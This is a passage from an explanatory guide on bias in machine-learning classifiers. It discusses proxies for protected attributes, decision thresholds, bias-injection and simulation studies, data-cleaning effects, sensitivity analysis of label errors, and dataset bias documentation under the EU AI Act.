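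### Leaving out the group attribute

Removing race or sex from the features, as many developers do to make a model treat everyone alike, only prevents the model from using the attribute directly. The model can still partly infer the group from proxy features, such as postal area or first name. Removing a feature can also leave a decision unchanged and alter only its explanation. Black and colleagues describe two credit models that give identical answers, although one appears to rely on gender and the other on income and tax payments.

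Leaving out the attribute can also increase errors. If r_A and r_B are the risks in each group for patients with features x, a well-trained model that doesn't know the group gives them the score

score = P(A | x) × r_A + P(B | x) × r_B

Suppose a symptom means a 30% risk of illness in group A and a 70% risk in group B, and 80% of the patients who have it belong to A. A model that doesn't use group membership gives them all a score of 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 70% = 38%, so at a threshold of 50% it misses every ill patient in B with this symptom. If the model also used group membership, it would score those patients at 70% and flag them all.

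If the model also uses postal area, the score rises to 54% in an area where 60% of patients with the symptom belong to B. The model then flags every patient there who has the symptom, including those from A, whose risk is 30%. It still misses patients from B who live elsewhere. A proxy therefore recovers some of the lost accuracy, but does so by scoring patients partly on who their neighbours are.

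Including the attribute helps most when the same facts mean different things in different groups, as with the blood test that needs two cut-offs, or COMPAS scores, which overstate women's risk relative to men's. Including it helps less when B has too few records for the model to estimate that group's pattern. It does harm when the labels are biased, because a model given group membership can learn that doctors record less illness in B.

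Even with accurate labels, including group membership as an input can widen a gap in error rates between groups. In the blood-marker example, the model had equal miss rates across groups only when it had no information about group, although it then made more errors in total. Where the law allows it, developers should train the model with and without group membership and compare every group's error rates before choosing a version.

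The American Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from considering race, sex, age and several other characteristics, but a lender may still be able to use group membership to test finished models and choose among them. Black and colleagues cite the legal scholar Kim, who argues that choosing the less discriminatory of two equally accurate models needs no special justification, because nobody is entitled to have a particular model chosen. Dai and colleagues note that legal scholars disagree about how far developers may use protected attributes to reduce disparities.

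### Where to set the threshold

The last choice can change the gap more than any of the others, and needs no training at all. It should start from the costs of the two errors. If a miss costs m and a false alarm costs f, flagging a patient with risk p is worthwhile when p × m is greater than (1 − p) × f. The threshold is therefore

t = f / (f + m)

The table applies four policies to the blood-marker illness. It assumes that each group has 1,000 patients, that 200 are ill in A and 50 in B, and that a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm.

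| Threshold | Misses in A | Misses in B | False alarms in A | False alarms in B | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for everyone | 38% | 68% | 5% | 1% | 1,032 |
| 10% for everyone | 8% | 27% | 28% | 8% | 565 |
| 20% in A, 5% in B | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% | 635 |
| 10% in A, 2.3% in B | 8% | 8% | 28% | 28% | 663 |

Much software defaults to a threshold of 50%, which is by far the worst policy here. This threshold gives a missed illness the same weight as an unnecessary test. Lowering it to 10% for everyone narrows the gap in miss rates from 30 percentage points to 19 and almost halves the total cost.

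Corbett-Davies and Goel defend using one threshold for everyone, which holds people with the same risk to the same standard. The objection is that ill patients in B are still three times as likely to be missed as those in A. The policy also depends on accurate risk estimates. If the model understates risk in B, a shared threshold of 10% is in effect stricter for that group.

Separate thresholds, which Blanzeisky and Cunningham list among the possible remedies, can equalise the error rates. Thresholds of 20% for A and 5% for B equalise both kinds of error, but compared with 10% for everyone, the clinic finds about 5 more ill patients in B and misses about 16 more in A. It could instead keep A's threshold at 10% and lower B's to 2.3%. That finds about 9 more ill patients in B but adds about 20 false alarms for each one, although the clinic had judged a miss to be only as bad as nine false alarms.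 In both cases, patients with the same risk get different results depending on their group. The clinic must also know each patient's group when it makes the decision, and American credit law forbids lenders to use protected characteristics in this way.

A threshold based on how bad each kind of error is depends on judgments that people disagree about. The harm from an error may also differ between patients. A missed illness is more dangerous for someone who lives far from the clinic and is unlikely to return, so a lower threshold makes sense for them. The clinic can set the threshold by distance or past attendance instead of group membership. That would still help group B if more of its patients live far away, and it would also help patients in group A with the same difficulty.

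For decisions that punish, Singh and Castillo propose resolving doubt in the person's favour. They give each prisoner the lowest risk score from their pool of similar models. Compared with a single scoring system, this reduced the false alarm rate on the 2019 releases from 43% to 28% but raised the miss rate from 17% to 31%. The method works much like raising the threshold, and it doesn't use group membership.

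### Data or algorithm

*An exploration of algorithmic discrimination in data and classification* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2018) shows that a model that reproduces every label in its training data also reproduces the difference in positive rates between groups, while a model's mistakes can enlarge, shrink or remove that difference. Some researchers hold that a learning algorithm can't be biased because it only reflects its training data, but this is only sure to be true when the model reproduces every label.

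Liu and colleagues give an example with two women and two men. One woman and one man have high incomes, so the data show no income difference between the sexes. The only feature is a performance rating, which is high for the woman with the high income and low for the other three people. A model that follows the rating is right about three of the four people, but it predicts a high income for half the women and none of the men. Liu and colleagues call the model discriminatory although its data were fair. A defender of the data-only view could fairly reply that the data were flawed because they lacked a feature that distinguishes the two men.

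Two results don't fit the claim that the data alone determine the gap between groups. Hooker and colleagues kept the photographs and labels the same and changed only the number of weights, yet error rates rose more for older people than for younger people. The models that Hays and colleagues tested also came from the same records, but their gaps differed because of random choices in training and in how the records were split.

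But Hooker and colleagues argue only that design amplifies bias already in the data. In the regularisation example, the penalty hurts B more only because B has fewer records of its warning sign, so either more records or a smaller penalty would help. The choice between them depends on which is easier to change. A hospital that buys a finished model usually can't add training records, but it can test the compressed version before using it and set its own threshold.

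## Finding out which cause matters most

To decide what to repair first, developers need to know how much each flaw adds to the gap. They can't measure this from the dataset alone, because nobody has a flawless copy to compare it with. Researchers therefore use bias injection, in which they add one flaw of known size to the training records, retrain the model and test it on unaltered records.

### Injecting one flaw at a time

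Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues did this in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) with five tables of records and two collections of medical images. These seven datasets gave eight comparisons between an advantaged and a disadvantaged group, because they examined the Adult data by both sex and marital status.

In some runs they removed 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group from the training and validation records. In others they kept everyone but changed 20%, 80% or all of that group's positive labels to negative. A positive label here is the one that benefits the person, such as good credit or a diagnosis that leads to treatment. They trained each model ten times and averaged the results. The table shows the gap in miss rates in percentage points, for logistic regression on the tabular data and neural networks on the images. Proxy strength is the AUC of a model that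 predicts a person's group from the other features, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Data and attribute | Unaltered | Whole group removed | 20% of positive labels flipped | All positive labels flipped | Proxy strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 | 0.93 |
| Adult, marital status | 36 | 29 | 43 | 63 | 0.99 |
| COMPAS, race | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 | 0.69 |
| Local crime rates, race | 33 | 28 | 39 | 67 | 0.98 |
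| Employment, race | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 0.68 |
| German credit, age | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 | 0.79 |
| Chest X-rays, sex | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 | 1.00 |
| Skin photographs, skin type | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 | 0.89 |

Removing 80% of the group made no statistically significant difference to the gap in any of the eight comparisons. Removing all of it widened the gap significantly in two (Adult by sex and the X-rays) and narrowed it in one (Adult by marital status). In six comparisons, flipping only a fifth of the group's positive labels left a wider gap than removing the whole group, and in the other two the gap was about the same.

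The damage from flipped labels depended on how well the other features revealed the group. In the four comparisons where this proxy strength was above 0.9, flipping every positive label left gaps of 48 to 67 points. In the COMPAS and employment data, where proxies were weakest, flips caused no significant change. The gap in the employment data was small because the model mostly couldn't tell the groups apart, but the wrong labels still did harm by making it miss more people in both.

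Ceccon and colleagues confirmed the role of proxies by removing the most revealing features from the Adult data one by one. As they removed more of these features, the flipped labels widened the gap less.

They also combined wrong labels with underrepresentation. In six of the eight comparisons with 20% of labels flipped, leaving the disadvantaged group out of training altogether gave a narrower gap than including it. They conclude that adding people with biased labels can be worse than leaving them out. The evidence for this is thin, because in five of those six the difference was smaller than its standard deviation across runs. In the sixth, Adult by marital status, leaving the group out narrowed the gap even with the original labels.

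### How far the result carries over

Ceccon and colleagues call their test data "unbiased", but they mean only that it is a random sample of the original dataset. The COMPAS test labels still record arrests rather than offences, and the X-ray labels come from a program that reads doctors' reports. If the original labels already understated illness in women, the experiment measures the effect of adding more label errors, using test labels that are themselves partly wrong.

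Removing people at random is also a mild form of underrepresentation. After an 80% cut, the Adult training data still included more than 2,000 women, which is plenty for logistic regression. In real records, the missing people often differ from those present, as with loan applicants whom a bank refused. If both groups follow the same pattern, a model can learn it from either one, as with Kumar and Cui's artificial genomes. Removing all women from Adult raised the gap from 8 to 21 points, probably because income depends on the features somewhat differently for women. Eight comparisons are too few to show how common such differences are.

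Some of the results are also noisy. A test set from the German data has only about 11 creditworthy people aged 25 or under, and the 7-point gap in the unaltered data has a standard deviation of 13 points.

So the experiment gives developers good reason to check the labels before collecting more records of the same kind, at least when a group already has thousands. It doesn't show that 50 records from group B are enough for a clinic. Ceccon and colleagues warn against using their results to justify neglecting inclusion. They recommend that developers with a few carefully labelled records from a disadvantaged group use them for testing rather than training.

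### Data simulated from known causes

In a simulation, researchers decide what the truth is, so they can measure every flaw against it. Baumann, Castelnovo and colleagues (2023), in *Bias on Demand*, built a generator for this purpose. In simplified form, let G be 1 for people in group B and 0 for people in group A. Each person has a resource R, such as skill or salary, and a true outcome Y that depends on it:

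R = random value − h₁G

S = aR − h₂G + noise, with Y = 1 if S is above average

The dataset may record both of them wrongly:

recorded R = R − m₁G + noise

recorded S = S − m₂G + noise, with a recorded label of 1 if recorded S is above average

The numbers h₁ and h₂ set the amount of historical bias, and m₁ and m₂ set the amount of measurement error against group B. When all four are zero, the groups are alike. Raising any one number adds a single flaw. The generator can also leave R out of the features, or shrink group B by keeping only the members with the lowest R.

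Baumann and colleagues trained random forests on data with increasing amounts of each flaw and scored the predictions against the true outcome. They also tried several remedies, including leaving group membership out of the features.

| Flaw | Effect of leaving group membership out |
|---|---|
| B really has fewer resources (h₁) | None, because R already carries the difference |
| The data understate B's resources (m₁) | Creates gaps that the model would otherwise have avoided |
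| B really has worse outcomes, given the same resources (h₂) | Equalises the rates of positive answers |
| The labels understate B's outcomes (m₂) | Removes the gaps |

The two measurement errors call for opposite treatment of group membership. If an entrance test understates the skill of everyone in B by 10 points, a model that knows each applicant's group can add the 10 points back. If the labels are too low for B, a model that knows the group learns to score B too low. A developer who sees only the recorded data may find lower test scores or fewer positive labels in B and be unable to tell whether the difference is real.

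Remedies that use the labels, such as equalising miss rates, failed when the labels were wrong. Leaving out group membership and equalising positive rates both worked. Baumann and colleagues point out that the second worked so well because the simulated label error lowers everyone in B by the same amount. It would work less well if clerks or doctors misjudged only some members of the group.

Developers can run the generator with a Python package, *BiasOnDemand*. *ProbLog4Fairness*, a later paper, uses it to test a method that builds an assumed flaw into training. A classifier predicts the true label, a short logic program converts this prediction into the label a biased recorder would have written down, and training compares that label with the actual record. In the tests, the method improved both accuracy and fairness on the true labels. But developers have to supply the rate of recording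 errors or estimate it from a sample with both true and recorded labels. If training has to estimate the error rate and learn the classifier at the same time, more than one combination fits the records equally well, and some of those classifiers are biased.

In *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers*, Inácio, Kokkinogenis and colleagues (2025) built a simulation in which two groups apply for loans. They varied the advantaged group's share of applicants from 50% to 80%, and multiplied its credit scores by up to 1.6 and the other group's by as little as 0.4. When the model trained on all the data at once, a constraint of equal approval rates ranked first for fairness in all 16 scenarios. This result follows partly from the ranking itself, which used the difference in approval rates as one of its two measures.

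The simulation is less useful for separating causes. Even with equal group sizes and no penalty, the disadvantaged group has less wealth and fewer jobs, cars and houses, and the model still missed more of that group's qualified applicants. The smallest nonzero penalty makes the scores of two otherwise equal applicants differ by a factor of 2.3, so measuring the effect of a 5% penalty would require another run.

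### Automated repair of existing flaws

Injected flaws may not resemble real ones. In *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making* (2024), Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues instead tested repairs of flaws already in five datasets on income, credit and heart disease. They trained and evaluated 26,400 models of three kinds. For each combination of dataset, model and repair, they compared 100 models trained on repaired records with 100 trained on unrepaired ones.

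They filled missing values with an average, the most common value or a constant. They replaced outliers (unusually high or low values) in much the same way. For labels, they used software that flags those that are improbable under a logistic regression, and flipped the flagged labels in the training records. The table shows how often each repair had a statistically significant effect when they compared groups by sex, race or age alone.

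| Repair | Wider gap in miss rates | Narrower gap in miss rates | Lower accuracy | Higher accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling missing values | 37% | 15% | 13% | 44% |
| Replacing outliers | 49% | 4% | 48% | 22% |
| Flipping suspect labels | 5% | 81% | 24% | 62% |

As in Ceccon's result, labels had the largest effect on the gap in miss rates. But flipping suspect labels worsened a second measure, the difference between groups in how often a positive answer is right, in 48% of cases and improved it in 33%. Filling missing values did better when Guha and colleagues compared groups defined by two attributes at once, such as black women and white men, narrowing the gap in miss rates slightly more often than it widened it.

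These figures describe repair methods and don't show how much harm the original flaws did. Nobody knows which labels in the five datasets are wrong. The software may have flipped correct labels of unusual people, and may find errors less reliably in some groups than in others. The "unrepaired" data also needed some treatment of missing values, so Guha and colleagues deleted incomplete training records and filled the gaps in the test records. The first row therefore compares filling with deletion. The researchers also left the test labels unchanged, so any errors there remained.

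The results give a good reason to test a repair before adopting it. In 37 of 40 combinations of dataset, attribute, type of flaw and fairness measure, at least one repair did not make matters worse. In 23, at least one improved fairness, and in 17, at least one improved both fairness and accuracy. A developer who applies the default repair to every dataset will often miss a better one.

### Repairing one step at a time

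Developers can run the injection experiment in reverse on their own model, removing one flaw at a time:

1. Set aside test records with the best labels available, such as patients whom doctors have re-examined, and use the same people in every run.
2. Train the current model about ten times with different random seeds. Record each group's miss rate and false alarm rate as well as the gap.
3. Repair one step and leave the others as they were. Tune the model's settings again and retrain with the same seeds.
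4. Undo that repair and try the next one.
5. Try the repairs in combination.

The test labels have to be correct before the developers evaluate even the current model. If they corrected the test labels along with the training labels, the gap could change even if the model's answers stayed the same. For missing values, the test records should match what the model will receive after the repair. The developers therefore need to include the recovered blood test results in the test records if the clinic plans to give everybody the blood test, but not if it only wants to complete its old files.

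Ten seeds show how much the gap varies with chance in training, but every run uses the same test patients, so the developers also have to resample those patients and recalculate the difference between the two models each time. Comparing both models on the same patients lets them estimate this difference more precisely than the gap itself.

A repair can shift all of a model's scores, so measuring fairness at only one threshold may mislead. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi, 2025) presents FairPrep, a tool that trains the same model on original and altered data and measures fairness at every threshold from 0.01 to 0.99. On the Adult data, fairness measures varied greatly with the threshold, and reweighing made most of them steadier.

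Three repairs can be combined in 8 ways, counting the one with no repairs. Five can be combined in 32 ways, which means training 320 models if each combination is run with ten seeds. If that is too many, the developers can try each repair alone, all of them together, and all of them except one.

The order of the repairs can also matter. *Data Cleaning for Accurate, Fair, and Robust Models* (2019) describes tests that combined removing planted false records, removing duplicates and adjusting the data for fairness. On one dataset, adjusting for fairness first gave a less fair model than adjusting last, because the fairness step depends on the other two. For instance, weights that balance two groups no longer do so if removing duplicates later deletes half of one group's records.

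Running the whole series twice is also worthwhile. Guha and colleagues found that a bug in the benchmark software they had built on sometimes attached results to the wrong repair. They fixed it and repeated their entire study to check that the results agreed.

### When the effects don't add up

Suppose a hospital's model misses 20% of ill patients in group A and 40% in group B, a gap of 20 percentage points. The developers suspect that wrong labels and missing blood tests in group B cause the gap. They repair each flaw alone and then both together, and group A's miss rate stays at 20% throughout.

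| | Blood tests missing | Blood tests recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Labels as recorded | 20 points | 15 points |
| Labels corrected | 12 points | 4 points |

Correcting the labels removes 8 points and recovering the tests removes 5, which adds up to 13. But the two repairs together remove 16.

The difference depends on whether patients have a blood test on record. Of 1,100 ill patients in B, 800 have one and 300 don't. The current model finds 520 of the tested patients (65%) and 140 of the untested ones, or 660 in all (60%). When trained on correct labels, it uses B's test results better and finds 608 of the tested patients (76%). It still finds only 140 of the untested ones, so the total rises to 748 (68%).

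If the hospital instead recovers the missing tests and keeps the old labels, the model finds 65% of all 1,100 patients, or 715. With both repairs it finds 76%, or 836. The extra 3 points are 33 people, 11% of the 300 untested patients. The model can find them only if it has their test results and has learned from correct labels what those results mean.

The share of the gap due to labels therefore depends on the order of the repairs. Correcting the labels removes 8 points if the tests are still missing and 11 if the hospital has already recovered them. Averaging over both orders gives 9.5 points for labels and 6.5 for missing tests. These add up to the 16 points that both repairs remove together, but the split is a convention, and no actual repair would give the hospital a 9.5-point improvement. The table is more useful for decisions. If the hospital can afford only one repair and they cost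 the same, it should correct the labels. The 4 points that remain after both repairs have some other cause or come from chance.

The effects of different causes can also overlap. In the earlier regularisation example, either more records from B or a smaller penalty would have closed the gap, so adding the two effects would count the same gap twice.

Small test sets make such comparisons hard. The difference between the 12-point and the 15-point gap comes from 33 of 1,100 patients. With only 40 ill patients from B, the same difference would come from about one person, and the developers could not tell which repair was better.

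### Flaws that nobody can repair

Some flaws in the data can't be fixed. For example, a court can't find out about every unreported crime, and a bank can't learn whether the applicants it refused ten years ago would have repaid their loans. Developers can still use sensitivity analysis, which means assuming the flaw is a certain size and calculating how much the gap between groups could change as a result.

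The clinic's first model misses 160 of 800 recorded ill patients in A and 80 of 200 in B. Suppose doctors overlooked some ill patients but never diagnosed an illness that wasn't there. If 1% of B's 2,000 labels are wrong, doctors overlooked 20 ill patients there. In the worst case the model missed them all, and B's true miss rate is 100 out of 220, or 45%. In the best case it flagged them all, and the rate is 80 out of 220, or 36%. If A's labels are accurate, its miss rate is 20%, so the gap is between 16 and 25 percentage points and the conclusion holds.

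If 5% of the labels in each group are wrong, B's miss rate could be from 27% to 60% and A's from 13% to 47%. The true gap then lies between 47 points against B and 20 points against A. The range is so wide because the illness is rare, so an error in 5% of all labels means one overlooked patient for every two recorded.

Developers can also work out how much label error could overturn the conclusion. The gap could disappear once 2% of labels in each group are wrong, since both miss rates could then be 33%. But the model would have to miss every overlooked patient in A and catch every one in B, which is unlikely.

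*The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) automates the calculation for more complicated cases. The developers first draw a diagram of what influences what, including how the recorded data came to differ from the truth. They choose a number that measures the size of the flaw, such as the share of wrong labels, and add anything else they know. Software then finds the smallest and largest gap consistent with the data and these assumptions. The developers repeat this for larger and larger flaws.

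Fawkes and colleagues looked for three flaws in 14 datasets that fairness researchers often use. They found poor stand-ins for the outcome in 69%, missing parts of the population in 85%, and the effects of an organisation's other decisions also in 85%. A bank's decision to charge some borrowers higher interest, for example, makes them more likely to default. About 60% of the datasets had all three flaws.

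Two small flaws in the data can together make a fairness measurement almost completely uncertain. Fawkes and colleagues trained a model on the Adult dataset to have equal error rates across groups, then calculated how large the gap could be if up to 5% of labels were wrong and 5% of the population was missing from the data. The gap could be as large as the measure allows. In tests on all 14 datasets, differences in positive rates were the least sensitive to these flaws, because calculating them doesn't require the true outcome. They are therefore easier to measure, but they don't show any better who gets wrong answers.

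A wide range doesn't mean that the true gap is large, because the limits describe the worst cases. Assumptions narrow the range, sometimes too much. If the police catch a random sample of reoffenders and never arrest anyone wrongly, the recorded data give the true miss rate exactly. But if they mostly catch people who live in heavily patrolled areas, the same calculation makes the estimate look more certain than it is. Fawkes and colleagues recommend starting with as few assumptions as possible and adding them one at a time, to see which ones the conclusion depends on.

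### What to document

Ceccon and colleagues propose that every dataset come with a Data Bias Profile, a short set of measurements that developers can make without any flawless data. It has three parts:

- Representation difference is the advantaged group's share of the records minus the disadvantaged group's share. For the clinic it is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which is no fault if the patients are divided in the same way.
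- Separation difference is meant to detect label bias. It measures how much better a model separates positives from negatives when the positives come from the advantaged group.
- Proxy strength is the AUC for predicting group membership from the other features, as in the first table.

To calculate the separation difference, let AUC(g, h) be the chance that the model ranks a random positive from group g above a random negative from group h. With A as the advantaged group,

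separation difference = ½ [AUC(A, B) − AUC(B, A) + AUC(A, A) − AUC(B, B)]

When Ceccon and colleagues injected flaws, each measure generally responded to its own flaw and changed little under the others, though the separation difference barely responded on COMPAS. The profile also helped indicate which remedies might work. In Adult grouped by marital status, the profile showed strong proxies, and removing the single most revealing feature greatly reduced the gaps. The same step did almost nothing in the employment data, where proxies were weak.

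The profile can't prove that labels are biased. A high separation difference may only mean that the features predict the outcome less well in one group, which the noise term described earlier would also capture. A low difference doesn't prove that the labels are good either. The injected errors were random, which made the labels harder to predict, but if doctors consistently overlook patients with mild symptoms, a model can learn that pattern and predict the wrong labels very well. The profile also has no cut-off for too much bias, so for now it is best for comparing datasets.

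Documentation of this kind is becoming a legal matter in the European Union. Article 10 of the AI Act covers the data behind high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, lending and medicine. Providers must examine their data for biases likely to "lead to discrimination prohibited under Union law", among other harms, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. Ceccon and colleagues note that the rules leave open how to do this.

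The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Providers need to check which date applies to their kind of system.

Developers should keep the table of repairs, including the number of seeds, the intervals and each group's error rates. They should also record where the labels came from, how many they rechecked in each group, and why values are missing. For flaws they couldn't repair, they should record the range from the sensitivity analysis and the assumptions behind it. If a hospital later finds that 5% of its labels are wrong, it can then quickly check whether the reported gap is still meaningful.
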